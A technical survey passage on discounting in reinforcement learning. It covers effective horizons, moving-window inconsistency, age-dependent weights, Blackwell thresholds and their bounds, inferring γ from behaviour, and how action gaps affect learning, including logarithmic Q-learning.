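If no reward exceeds R_max, the rewards from step H onward can add at most γ^H·R_max/(1−γ) to the return, however long the agent runs. If rewards are also never negative, an agent that finds and follows the best plan for the first H steps, ignoring later rewards, loses at most this same amount of discounted return compared with the best policy.

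Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study a theoretical agent that learns to predict the return that will follow each of its actions. The agent can never observe a full return, because that would take forever, so they compute the return from only the first H rewards. They also multiply every return by 1−γ, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 1. With H set to the ε-horizon, the shortened return differs from the full one by at most ε.

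Without that rescaling, a small share of the weight can still be a substantial amount. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 100. Rewards beyond step 459 account for under 1% of that, but they can still add up to 0.99, almost as much as the largest possible immediate reward. To keep their total below 0.01, H must be at least 917.

The bound is tight, because an agent that earns R_max on every step from H onwards reaches it exactly. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either earn 0.02 on every step forever, or earn nothing for 459 steps and then 1 on every step forever. The first option has a discounted value of 2 and the second about 0.99, so the agent chooses the first, even though the second gives fifty times as much reward on every step after the first 459.

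The bound does not depend on the agent's age. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps ahead carry just under 1% of the remaining weight, both at the start and after a million steps. Leike calls a horizon bounded if, for each ε, a single constant limits it at every age. Geometric discounting, which uses a constant γ, has this property. An agent can learn from experience exactly what lies 1,000 steps away, but this does not change the weight of a reward there, which stays at about 0.00004.

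### Rewards beyond the horizon still count

The bound limits total discounted reward, not how far the agent will go for a goal. In the long corridor, the agent with γ = 0.96 walks 50 steps to the far goal, although its effective horizon is 25 steps and its half-life is 17. The far reward keeps only 13% of its value at that distance, but it is ten times as large as the near one, so it is still worth more.

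Half-lives give a quick way to check such cases: at γ = 0.96, every 17 extra steps double the reward that the far goal needs to offer. Rearranged, the approximate limit on the delay difference D also gives the effective horizon that an agent needs if it is to choose the far goal:

1/(1−γ) > D / ln(R/r)

For 45 extra steps and a tenfold reward, the right-hand side is 19.5. The exact value at the switching discount is 20.0, so the rule is off by half a step. If the far reward were only twice as large as the near one, the agent would need an effective horizon of about 65 steps, and if it were a hundred times as large, about 10 would do. (The rule covers a choice between two rewards. Where a task has many, the corresponding quantity is the Blackwell threshold, above which raising γ further leaves the best policy unchanged.)

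At γ = 0.95, most of the weight lies roughly within the next 10 to 20 steps, but Hutter's remark that such an agent cannot or will not plan further ahead is not literally true. In the corridor, the agent narrowly prefers the near goal, but if the far reward rises from 10 to 11, it walks 50 steps to the far goal instead. If there is only one goal and no other reward, it will walk any distance to reach it, because even a tiny positive value is more than zero.

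### A window with a hard edge

An agent would behave quite differently if it gave full weight to the rewards of the next H steps, counting the present one, and no weight to anything later. This window moves forward with the agent at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* uses a small example to show how badly such an agent can behave.

An agent moves along a row of cells. In each cell it can move right for no reward, or move up for a reward that rules out any others. Moving up earns 1/2 in the first cell, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on towards 1. With a window of H = 2, the agent counts rewards on the current step and the next in full. In the first cell, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 on the next step, so it moves right, intending to move up next. In the second cell, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 on the next step and moves right again. The same happens in every cell, so the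 agent never collects a reward.

With geometric discounting, an agent that moves up after t steps to the right values that plan at γ^t·(t+1)/(t+2). One more step to the right multiplies the weight by γ and increases the reward slightly. The gain in reward shrinks as t grows while the loss from discounting stays the same, so at some point the delay stops paying. Comparing the values for t and t+1 shows that the agent keeps moving right only as long as

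(t+2)² < 1/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, the agent moves up after two steps and collects a reward of 3/4. At γ = 0.999, it waits for 30 steps and collects 31/32. In both cases, it follows the plan it made at the start.

Removing the discount doesn't fix the window agent's problem. With γ = 1 and no end to the task, moving up later is always better than moving up now. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a similar example. An agent may take l days of holiday after every √l days of uninterrupted work, and it receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. If it lives for 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and then rest for 10,000. The initial period of work grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an agent that lives forever never takes a holiday.

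A fixed final step avoids this problem because it doesn't move away as the agent approaches it. *Time Consistent Discounting* notes that an agent which counts every reward up to that step, and none after it, never abandons its plan. But the designer must know in advance how long the agent will run.

Moving windows are nevertheless common. Game programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and, as Hutter describes for chess, roughly estimate the value of the positions where the search ends. *Time Consistent Discounting* finds that serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps improving as the player waits.

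An agent that discounts future rewards may also have a search limit, so rewards lose weight gradually with delay and count for nothing beyond the limit. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested the planning agent that could take a reward of 4 immediately or wait for a larger one, here 1,000 after six steps. One of their discounts required a short search, and they chose a depth of 7 because it was the smallest at which the agent could detect the delayed reward. At a smaller depth, the agent would have missed that reward under any discount factor. Their geometric agents searched 10 steps ahead. Even the far-sighted ones sometimes planned to switch to the small reward near the end of the plan, where the second large reward lay beyond the search limit.

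### A task too long for any horizon

Hutter argues that no fixed horizon is long enough for every task, because for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses, where the first player makes at most five moves, but far too short for chess. The same can be proved for the two-goal corridor. An agent with a fixed γ below 1 accepts only a limited number of extra steps for a larger reward, so it chooses the near goal if the corridor is long enough. As before, this counts against γ only if the discount is artificial.

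The cap also affects how much an agent explores. Hutter cites results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly about its uncertainty can get stuck playing the worse machine.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines. One always gives a reward of 0.9. The other gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and a single try reveals which. With γ = 0.99, staying with the known machine is worth 90. If the agent gives the unknown machine a 5% chance of being the good one, trying it is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.99 × 90 = 89.6, so the agent stays with the known machine. Trying the other would lose at most 0.9, once, and could gain 0.1 on every step forever. But discounting limits the value of that gain after the first step to 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, and a 5% chance of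 9.9 is too little to justify the try. The agent would have to put the chance above about 8% to try the unknown machine at γ = 0.99, but only above 0.9% at γ = 0.999. Because the horizon never grows, an agent that declines now will decline on every later step for the same reason.

### Letting the horizon grow with age

Hutter proposes weighting a reward by the step at which it arrives instead of by its delay from the present. If the agent's steps are numbered from 1 at the start of its life, a reward at step i gets the weight 1/(i(i+1)). This equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so when the weights from step k onwards are added up, every term except the first cancels and the sum is 1/k. The weights from step k+h onwards sum to 1/(k+h), which is half of 1/k when h = k. The half-weight horizon at step k is therefore k steps, or 100 steps at step 100 and 10,000 steps at step 10,000.

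In the long corridor, an agent with these weights chooses according to its age. If it starts at step k, the near reward arrives at step k+5 and the far one at step k+50. The far goal wins when

10 / ((k+50)(k+51)) > 1 / ((k+5)(k+6))

which holds from k = 16 onwards. Released at step 15 or earlier, the agent goes left, and released at any later time, it goes right. Under a constant γ, by contrast, a wait before the start never affects the choice.

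One of Hutter's reward sequences shows the difference on a larger scale. It consists of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, so the average reward tends to 1/2. The agent reaches the run of 1,000 zeros after about 500,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, almost all of its weight then falls on that run, so the value is close to 0. A thousand steps later, at the start of the next run of ones, the value is close to 1, and it swings between these extremes forever. With the weights 1/(i(i+1)), half of the agent's weight at step 500,000 covers roughly the next 414 runs, and the value settles at 1/2.

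Other weights make the horizon grow at other speeds:

| Weight of a reward at step i | Half-weight horizon at age k |
|---|---|
| γ^i | constant |
| 1/i³ | about 0.41k |
| 1/(i(i+1)) | k |
| 1/i^1.5 | about 3k |
| 1/(i·ln² i) | about k² |

Leike adds a slower one, e^(−√i)/√i, whose horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age. Hutter favours weights that depend on the length of the shortest computer program that prints the number i. Their horizon grows faster than any computable function, so nobody can calculate it. In practice, he thinks a horizon proportional to age might be enough. He points out that the designer then doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

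These agents stick to their plans, unlike the window agent, which keeps changing its mind. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each later time, its weights for the remaining dates are its original weights for those dates multiplied by some constant. Weights attached to dates meet this condition because each date keeps its weight. So if one of these agents knows at step 10 that it must wait until step 20 to enter the corridor, it already plans to go right. Among weights that depend on delay alone, only γ^d meets the condition. A designer who wants consistent plans must therefore either accept a constant horizon or let the weights depend on the agent's age.

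The second choice also has drawbacks. Under a constant γ, each state has one value and one best action. When the weights depend on age, the best action in the same cell can change from left at step 15 to right at step 16, so the agent has to learn or compute a value for every combination of state and age. Restarting the program also makes the agent short-sighted again, even if it keeps everything it has learned.

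Lamont and colleagues also ran into a numerical problem when they tested weights of the form i^(−β). Their agent took the small reward while it was young and the large one later, as the theory predicts. But as the weights shrank, so did the differences in value between actions, and the search's exploration term would have outweighed them. They had to reduce that term to a tenth of its size and increase the number of simulated futures from 10,000 to 100,000. The longer search took too much computation, so they cut its depth to 7.

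## How high the discount factor must be when a task has many rewards

When an agent chooses between a small near reward and a larger far one, there is a single switching discount, above which it always chooses the far one. A task with more rewards can have several discounts at which the agent's choice changes. An agent with a high γ may then make the same choice as one with a very low γ, while an agent with an intermediate γ chooses differently.

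### A choice that switches twice

Samiei and colleagues give a small example called the hazard fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50 at delay 1 and −50 at delay 2. The agent goes right when

50γ − 50γ² > 10

which rearranges to 5γ² − 5γ + 1 < 0. The left side is zero at γ = (5 ± √5)/10, or about 0.276 and 0.724, and it is negative only between these two values. So the agent goes right for γ between 0.276 and 0.724, and left for any other γ.

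At γ = 0.2 the right branch is worth 8, less than the reward of 10, because discounting reduces the 50 too much. At γ = 0.5 the branch is worth 12.5, because the agent counts half of the 50 but only a quarter of the loss that follows it. At γ = 0.8 the loss counts almost as much as the gain, and the branch is worth 8 again. Without discounting, the gain and the loss cancel, so the branch is worth 0.

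The differences between two branches' rewards at each delay limit how many times the choice between them can switch as γ changes. Here, subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right's gives −10, 50, −50. The discounted sum of these differences is a polynomial in γ, and its roots are the discount factors at which the two branches are worth the same. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its list of coefficients has sign changes. This list has two sign changes, so the choice can switch at most twice. With one near goal and one far goal, the list holds only −r and then R, so there is one sign change and one switching discount. If gains and losses keep alternating along a branch, the choice can switch many times.

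### Three tasks with a limit of 12 steps

For three of their 12-step grid tasks, van Seijen and colleagues plotted the undiscounted score of the optimal policy for each γ. Differences in score between discount factors therefore come from the objective, not from difficulty in learning.

In task A, where a small penalty comes before a large reward, the formula for two goals explains why agents with high discount factors score better. If the penalty has size c and the reward R comes D steps later, accepting the penalty increases the discounted return when γ^D > c/R, so the agent needs a γ above (c/R)^(1/D).

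In Task B, a far-sighted agent goes to the large object first and runs out of time. The same can happen in the long corridor. Suppose the far reward is 20 instead of 10, the agent can collect both rewards, and the run stops after 80 steps. An agent with γ below about 0.957 goes left first, collects 1 at delay 5 and 20 at delay 60, and scores 21. An agent with a higher γ goes right first and scores only 20, because it would need 105 steps to reach the small reward. Its discounted objective doesn't include the time limit, and without the limit, going right first gives the higher discounted return at that γ.

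In task C, wind pushes the agent to the left with 40% probability on every step, whatever action it takes, and may carry it into an object with a negative reward. A detour reduces this risk but uses more steps. The best γ is intermediate, but no γ achieves the best possible score. The best policy depends on how many of the 12 steps remain, while a discounted-optimal policy can choose the same action in a given cell at every step.

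The best discount factor also depends on the map in larger tasks. Samiei and colleagues trained agents with ten different discount factors, nine with effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps and one without discounting. On a 25 × 25 grid with 40 rewards of 1, the best agents had horizons of 16 and 32 steps. The best horizon rose from 16 to 32 when the rewards were spread more widely, and higher factors also did better when each cluster had fewer rewards. In a task with one goal worth 40 among lava cells, horizons from 32 to 512 steps did best. In a task with eight small rewards and a jackpot that disappears after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. A short horizon works well for an agent surrounded by rewards because another one is always close by. However, these results come from training, and γ affects how easily an agent learns as well as what it aims for.

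### The Blackwell threshold

In a finite task, the best policy may change many times as γ rises, but it stops changing at some value below 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy stays optimal at every higher factor below 1. It is 0.724 in the hazard fork and about 0.957 in the original long corridor. The corridor's threshold is higher than the 0.950 for the agent's starting cell because the definition covers every cell.

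The word "every" in the definition matters when policies tie. Suppose the left branch of the hazard fork gives 12.5 instead of 10. Going left is then optimal at every γ, but at γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth just as much, so an agent with that γ may go right. The threshold is therefore 0.5. As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, researchers have often overlooked such ties between a policy that is optimal for all γ close to 1 and one that is not.

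David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a policy of this lasting kind exists in every finite task. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof and extend it to the threshold:

1. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. For each γ, at least one of them is optimal.
2. The values of such a policy satisfy one linear equation per state. Each value equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
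3. The difference between the values of two policies in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials. Either it is zero for every γ, or it is zero at only finitely many points.
4. For each pair of policies and each state, take the largest γ below 1 at which the difference reaches zero. There are finitely many pairs and states, so the largest of all these numbers is itself below 1. Above it no difference changes sign, and a policy that is optimal at one γ remains optimal at all higher ones.

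This largest number may lie above the true threshold, because the last two policies to change places may both be worse than a third.

The argument fails if the number of states is infinite. In the endless row of cells where moving up earns 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, an agent with a higher γ always waits longer to move up, so no policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

A policy that is optimal for all γ close to 1 also has the highest average reward per step, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. But it may not have the highest score when the run has a step limit that the agent ignores. In the 80-step version of the corridor, raising γ towards 1 makes the agent go right first and lose a point.

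### How close to 1 the threshold can be

With two goals, the discount factor must exceed γ* = (r/R)^(1/D) for the agent to prefer the larger, more distant reward R to the nearer reward r. This threshold approaches 1 as the delay difference D grows, because the exponent 1/D shrinks towards zero. It also approaches 1 as r/R approaches 1.

| r/R | D | γ* | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.950 | 20 |
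| 0.1 | 450 | 0.9949 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 0.99949 | 1,955 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 0.9977 | 428 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 0.99978 | 4,478 |

No discount factor below 1 is therefore high enough for every task, even if all tasks have the same map, because the rewards can always be closer in size. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, the ratio of a smaller reward to a larger one is at most (W−1)/W, and the agent needs a horizon of at most roughly D times W.

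A task with several rewards can require a higher discount factor than this. For example, an agent might be able to either stay where it is for a reward of 0 or go round a loop of 21 cells, with a reward of −1 on each of the first ten steps and +1 on each of the next eleven. The rewards in each lap sum to 1, but the negative ones come first. The loop is worth entering only when γ is above 0.991, which is an effective horizon of about 111 steps, even though a lap takes only 21 steps and no reward is larger than 1. For a loop of 201 cells, with 100 rewards of −1 followed by 101 of +1, the agent needs a horizon of about 10,000 steps. The required horizon grows with the square of the loop's length.

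Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study how high the discount factor may need to be in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. They assume that all rewards are whole numbers and describe a task by three numbers: the number of states n, the size W of the largest reward or penalty, and a whole number M such that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. When M = 1, nothing is random. Their results cover two-player games, which include single-agent tasks as a special case.

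### Bounds when moves are random

Their worst example with random moves works like a ladder. An agent at the bottom can stay there for a reward of 0 or try to climb, which gives a reward of −1 each time it starts. The climb takes ten moves, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 on every step forever.

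Without discounting, the agent should keep trying, because it loses about 1,024 in reward on average before it reaches the top and then earns reward forever. With discounting, each try loses 1 and has one chance in 1,024 of leading to an income worth 1/(1−γ), minus a little for the ten steps it takes to get there. Trying is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about 1,034 steps. This ladder has eleven states, and each further state doubles the required horizon, so 21 states require more than a million steps. In general, the horizon in this example must exceed (2W−1)·M^(n−1) steps.

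In earlier examples, the horizon grew more slowly. Allamigeon and colleagues review two constructions, both dependent on randomness, in which it grows like 2^(n/3), doubling with every three additional states. Boros and colleagues published one in 2013 that has random moves in only one state but uses rewards up to the order of n^20. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan published the other in 2025, with rewards of only 0 and 1.

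The proof of the upper bound uses the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, which is close to 0 when γ is close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues show that the rate at the threshold is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, obtained by comparing two policies that differ in a single state. After dividing out any factors of the rate itself, the constant term has an absolute value of at least 1. If the rate is tiny, the other terms can cancel this constant only if some coefficient is huge. A limit on the coefficients therefore keeps the rate away from 0 and the threshold away from 1.

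The resulting bound on the horizon is less than 16W·(2M)^(n−1) steps. For eleven states with M = 2 and W = 1, its exact form gives about 3.8 million steps, compared with 1,034 for the ladder. The horizon needed for the worst task of that size is somewhere between the two. The polynomials that Andersson and Miltersen used in 2009 would give a bound of about 10^95. The bound now depends on M exactly as the ladder does, but it is still larger by a factor that grows roughly like 2^n.

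### Bounds when moves are certain

A ladder of this kind needs randomness, so for deterministic tasks Allamigeon and colleagues use loops like the one with 21 cells. The rewards around a loop can be any list of whole numbers, and the threshold for entering the loop is the largest root below 1 of the polynomial with those coefficients. For example, a loop of three cells with rewards −10, 50 and −50 has a threshold of 0.724, the same as in the hazard fork.

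The problem is then to find small coefficients that give a root very close to 1. In the harder loops, the rewards sum to exactly zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by its delay, by the square of its delay, and so on for many powers. The loop's value near γ = 1 is then so close to zero that it can change sign at a γ extremely close to 1.

| Moves | Every task needs a horizon of at most | Some tasks need at least |
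|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, W fixed | exp(c·√n·log n) | exp(c·(n·log n)^(1/3)) |
| Random | 16W·(2M)^(n−1) | (2W−1)·M^(n−1) |

Here c is a positive constant that can differ between entries. Both deterministic bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than 2^n. The lower one improves on the bound of exp(c·n^(1/5)·√(log n)) from *Deterministic Sub-exponential Algorithm for Discounted-sum Games with Unary Weights* (Asadi and colleagues, 2024).

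The deterministic upper bound does not cover all tasks, although the introduction to the 2026 paper presents it as though it did. The ladder with M = 2 needs a horizon of about 2^(n−1) steps, which exceeds exp(c·√n·log n) for large n, whatever the constant c. The bound also assumes that W stays fixed while n grows. An earlier version of its proof relied on a theorem from number theory that its author had first published without a necessary condition, and Allamigeon and colleagues supply a corrected argument.

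A much shorter horizon is enough in a deterministic task if the designer only wants the highest average reward per step and does not mind how ties are broken. About (2/3)·W·n³ steps always suffice. The hardest loops have an average reward of zero, the same as staying put, so either choice is acceptable. When moves are random, this weaker goal does not allow a shorter horizon. The average reward is 1 at the top of the ladder and 0 at the foot, so an agent that stays at the foot fails by this measure too.

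Researchers want upper bounds on the threshold mainly for computation. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) explain in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* that solving the discounted task with any γ above the threshold gives a policy that stays optimal as γ rises toward 1. The number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so a loose bound makes the calculation needlessly long. The bounds are of little use for choosing γ for a particular task, because they must cover the worst task with a given n, W and M. For example, a two-goal corridor with rewards of 1 and 10 needs a horizon of only about half its length.

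### Working backwards from behaviour to the discount factor

The same polynomials can also be used in reverse, to work out from an agent's actions which discount factors it could have, assuming that it maximises its discounted return. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues built an algorithm for this in 2024, based on a theorem that Richard Smallwood published in 1966. Smallwood showed that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals with one optimal policy for each, and that the policies of neighbouring intervals differ in only one state.

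Suppose that in the long corridor the agent goes to the near goal when it starts five steps away from it and to the far goal when it starts six steps away. The switching discounts for these two cells are 0.950 and 0.948, so γ must lie between them. The choices of a very short-sighted agent narrow γ down less. If it goes to the far goal from 27 steps away from the near one but not from 26, γ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.46. If an agent goes to the far goal from every cell between the two ends, γ is at least 0.957, but we cannot tell from its behaviour whether γ is 0.96 or 0.9999.

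Smallwood's theorem greatly reduces the number of policies the algorithm must compare with the observed one. A task with 20 states and two actions has over a million policies, but only 20 of them differ from the observed policy in a single state. For each of these 20, the algorithm finds the discount factors at which it and the observed policy have equal value, which are again roots of a polynomial. The algorithm keeps the roots at which the observed policy is optimal, sorts them and tests one point in each gap between them.

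The values of γ consistent with an agent's choice can form more than one interval. An agent that goes left in the hazard fork has a γ either below 0.276 or above 0.724, so it could be extremely impatient or quite patient. If the same agent waits for the jackpot of 200 in the trap-jackpot fork, its γ is at least 0.473 and must therefore be above 0.724.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this way of combining tasks in simulation. Their agent had a γ of 0.9 and faced 20 versions of a task in turn, each with different rewards and transition probabilities. After each version, they kept only the discount factors consistent with all the policies so far. With 10 states and with 100 states, both ends of the remaining range rounded to 0.90. The range was 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50.

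These results depend on the strong assumptions that the observer knows the rewards and transition probabilities and sees the agent's action in every state, and that the agent makes no mistakes. The paper relaxes the last assumption by accepting policies whose value is within a chosen percentage of the best. In the hazard fork, an exactly optimal agent that goes right must have a γ between 0.276 and 0.724. If its policy's value may fall up to 10% short of the best, the range widens to between 0.235 and 0.765.

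## Why distant goals fade from a learned value function

If there is one goal and every move succeeds, an agent that knows the exact values takes the shortest route at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. But an agent that learns its values has only estimates, and far from the goal, the right action may be worth so little more than the wrong one that a small estimation error reverses their order. A low discount factor can therefore keep an agent from reaching a distant goal even when there is no nearer reward.

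### The action gap at a distance

Consider a row of cells with a reward R at one end, and an agent that needs d moves to get there. The last move brings the reward, at delay d−1, so moving towards the goal is worth γ^(d−1)·R. If the agent first steps the wrong way, it has to undo that step and arrives two steps late, which is worth γ^(d+1)·R. The action gap, the difference in value between the best and the second-best action, is

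γ^(d−1)·R − γ^(d+1)·R = γ^(d−1)·(1−γ²)·R

Raising γ has opposite effects on the two factors. The first, γ^(d−1), is the share of the reward's value that remains at this distance, and it grows with γ. The second, 1−γ², is the share of the remaining value that a two-step detour costs, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. To find the γ with the largest gap, set the derivative to zero:

(d−1)·γ^(d−2) − (d+1)·γ^d = 0

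which gives γ = √((d−1)/(d+1)), or roughly 1−1/d. The gap is therefore largest when the effective horizon is about as long as the distance to the goal. For a goal 50 steps away, the best γ is 0.980.

| γ | Gap 1 step from a reward of 1 | Gap 50 steps away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0011 | 175 |
| 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.0147 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.0122 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 1.05 |

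At 50 steps, the gap is more than 13 times as large at γ = 0.98 as at γ = 0.9. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the gap by only 17%, so setting γ somewhat too high does much less harm than setting it too low.

Suppose estimation errors can shift the comparison between two actions by 0.005. The agent may then choose wrongly when the goal is 36 or more steps away at γ = 0.9, or 139 or more at γ = 0.99. With a fixed γ, the gap between the two actions' values shrinks exponentially with distance. If the designer instead picks the γ that maximizes the gap at each distance d, the gap is about 0.74·R/d, where R is the reward at the goal. For a reward of 1 at 500 steps, that is 0.0015, compared with about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at γ = 0.9.

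### A chain on which only learning can fail

Van Seijen and colleagues tested this effect on a row of 50 states between two end states. Entering the left end gives a reward of 1, entering the right end gives −1, and all other moves give 0. According to their summary, Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors*, each action moves the agent in the intended direction 75% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Going left is the best action in every state, whatever the discount factor. A learned policy scores 1 if it goes left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise.

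The learner uses tile coding, which computes a state's value by adding up the weights of the tiles that cover it. A tile of width 3 covers three neighbouring states, so changing its weight changes the values of all three. The experiment used widths of 1, 2, 3 and 5. A width of 1 gives each state its own weight, as in a table. Wider tiles overlap in a way that still lets the weights represent any value function exactly, so a failure can't come from a lack of capacity.

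The algorithm updated every action in every state in turn, with a step size of 0.001, so exploration can't explain a failure either. Van Seijen and colleagues averaged the score over the first 10,000 of these sweeps, and again between sweeps 100,000 and 110,000.

With tiles wider than one state, the final score fell sharply once γ dropped below a threshold, and wider tiles had higher thresholds. The table did well at every discount factor because updating one entry doesn't change the others, so it can store two tiny values in the right order as easily as two large ones. The all-or-nothing score probably makes the drop look more sudden, since a policy that fails only in a few distant states scores the same as one that fails everywhere.

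### Small gaps or uneven gaps

When van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which also multiplies every action gap by 100, the results hardly changed. They had expected the threshold to fall if the common explanation, that a low γ makes the action gaps too small, was right.

The gaps between action values might instead be too small relative to the values. To test this, they raised every action value by exactly 100 by adding a reward of 100·(1−γ) to each ordinary move and 100 to each move that ends the episode. This kept the gaps the same but made each a tiny fraction of the values, so learning should have gotten worse if relative size were the problem. Again, there was no significant change.

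They concluded that the trouble comes from how much the action gaps differ between states. They measured this with κ, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the action gap over all states where the gap is not zero. In the row of cells with one reward, the logarithm of the gap falls by the same amount with each step of distance. For distances from 1 to 50, κ is about 0.06 at γ = 0.99, 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 4.3 at γ = 0.5. Neither of the two tests changes κ, because multiplying the rewards by 100 adds 2 to every logarithm, and raising all values by the same amount leaves the gaps unchanged.

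Van Seijen and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, which they say needs further experiments. Training that minimises squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state. At γ = 0.9, however, value estimates 50 steps from the goal need to be 175 times as accurate as those one step away. When states share weights, an error that is harmless near the goal can spread to distant states and reverse the choice of action there.

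### Learning the logarithm of the value

To test their explanation, they needed a way to even out the gaps without changing the best policy. Logarithmic Q-learning does this by storing the logarithm of each value. In the row of cells, the two actions are worth γ^(d−1)·R and γ^(d+1)·R, and the difference between their logarithms is

ln(γ^(d−1)·R) − ln(γ^(d+1)·R) = 2·ln(1/γ)

The gap in the logarithms does not depend on the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, it is 0.21 both next to the goal and fifty steps away.

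Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the method adds a small constant and stores ln(x + γ^k), with an optional scale and shift. For each update, it converts the next state's stored value back to an ordinary value, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward, and moves the stored number towards the logarithm of the result. The constant sets a cut-off, because values well below γ^k all have nearly the same logarithm once γ^k is added. When a reward of 1 is k steps away, the gap is about half its usual size, and at longer delays it soon disappears. A very large k causes a different problem, because actions worth exactly zero then get a very negative stored value, which makes the gaps between them and other actions huge.

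When outcomes are random, averaging the stored logarithms directly would underestimate the values, because the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The method therefore averages the ordinary values first, with one step size, and then updates the stored logarithm with another. It handles negative rewards by learning separate values for gains and losses and subtracting the second from the first. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that it converges to the same policy as ordinary Q-learning, provided the first step size shrinks to zero over time.

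With k = 200, the method found the best policy on the chain at every discount factor, including those where ordinary Q-learning had failed. This is good but not quite conclusive evidence for the explanation based on uneven gaps, because the method succeeded on this chain with the gaps still uneven in the values for losses. Only the gaps in the values for gains had become even. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a loss usually requires looking only a short way ahead.

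In a second example from Microsoft Research, the moves are deterministic and the agent chooses between a reward of 1 at the left end and 0.5 at the right end. With 50 states and γ = 0.9, it should go left from the 28 states nearest the left end and right from the other 22. Taking the logarithm does not change this policy, because a larger value always has a larger logarithm. Logarithmic Q-learning makes the policy easier to learn, but a designer who wants the agent to go left from every state still needs a higher γ or different rewards.

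The method also worked on a larger scale. Van Seijen and colleagues added it to DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning from the 2015 Atari work, and compared the two on 55 Atari games. They first tuned both on six games, with discount factors from 0.84 to 0.99. DQN did best at 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the logarithmic version did best at 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps. Microsoft Research describes the logarithmic mapping as beneficial overall. The logarithmic version did less well at much lower factors, such as 0.5, possibly because its other settings came from a method designed for high discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues doubt that a better match between the discounted objective and the game score fully explains the good result at 0.96.

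### How the rewards change the discount a task needs

A designer who cannot change γ can still change the rewards. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman treat the task's γ as fixed and define the subjective discount of a set of rewards as the lowest discount factor at which the desired policy remains optimal. Rewards with a low subjective discount lead to the desired policy even in an agent that looks only a short way ahead. They drew about 10 million random sets of rewards for a small grid world, and 5,000 produced the desired policy. Of these, the sets with low subjective discounts generally led to faster learning.

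The main example is a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at one end, and the goal is at the other. The action gap must be at least 0.01 in every state, and all rewards must be between −1 and 1.

| Rewards | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The smallest gap is at the starting state, 59 moves from the goal, where a wrong move leaves the agent in place and wastes one step. With a reward only at the goal, the gap there is γ^59·(1−γ), which is 0.0024 and cannot exceed 0.0062 for any γ. The first row therefore has no subjective discount, because the gap can't reach the minimum of 0.01. Without that minimum, any γ strictly between 0 and 1 would work. With a penalty per step, the gap is γ^59, which reaches 0.01 at γ = 0.9249.

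In the experiment, agents with the step penalty, with or without the goal reward, learned faster than agents with the goal reward alone. Exploration is a more likely cause than the larger gap. At γ = 0.95, each state's value under the step penalty is exactly 20 times its value under the goal reward, minus 20. This combines scaling and shifting, the two changes that made no difference in van Seijen and colleagues' tests, which had removed exploration. An agent that starts with all estimates at zero and receives only the goal reward wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. A step penalty lowers the estimate of every action the agent tries, which makes untried actions look better. The paper cites a 1993 analysis in which Koenig and Simmons found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward alone, but only with the square of that number under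 the step penalty.

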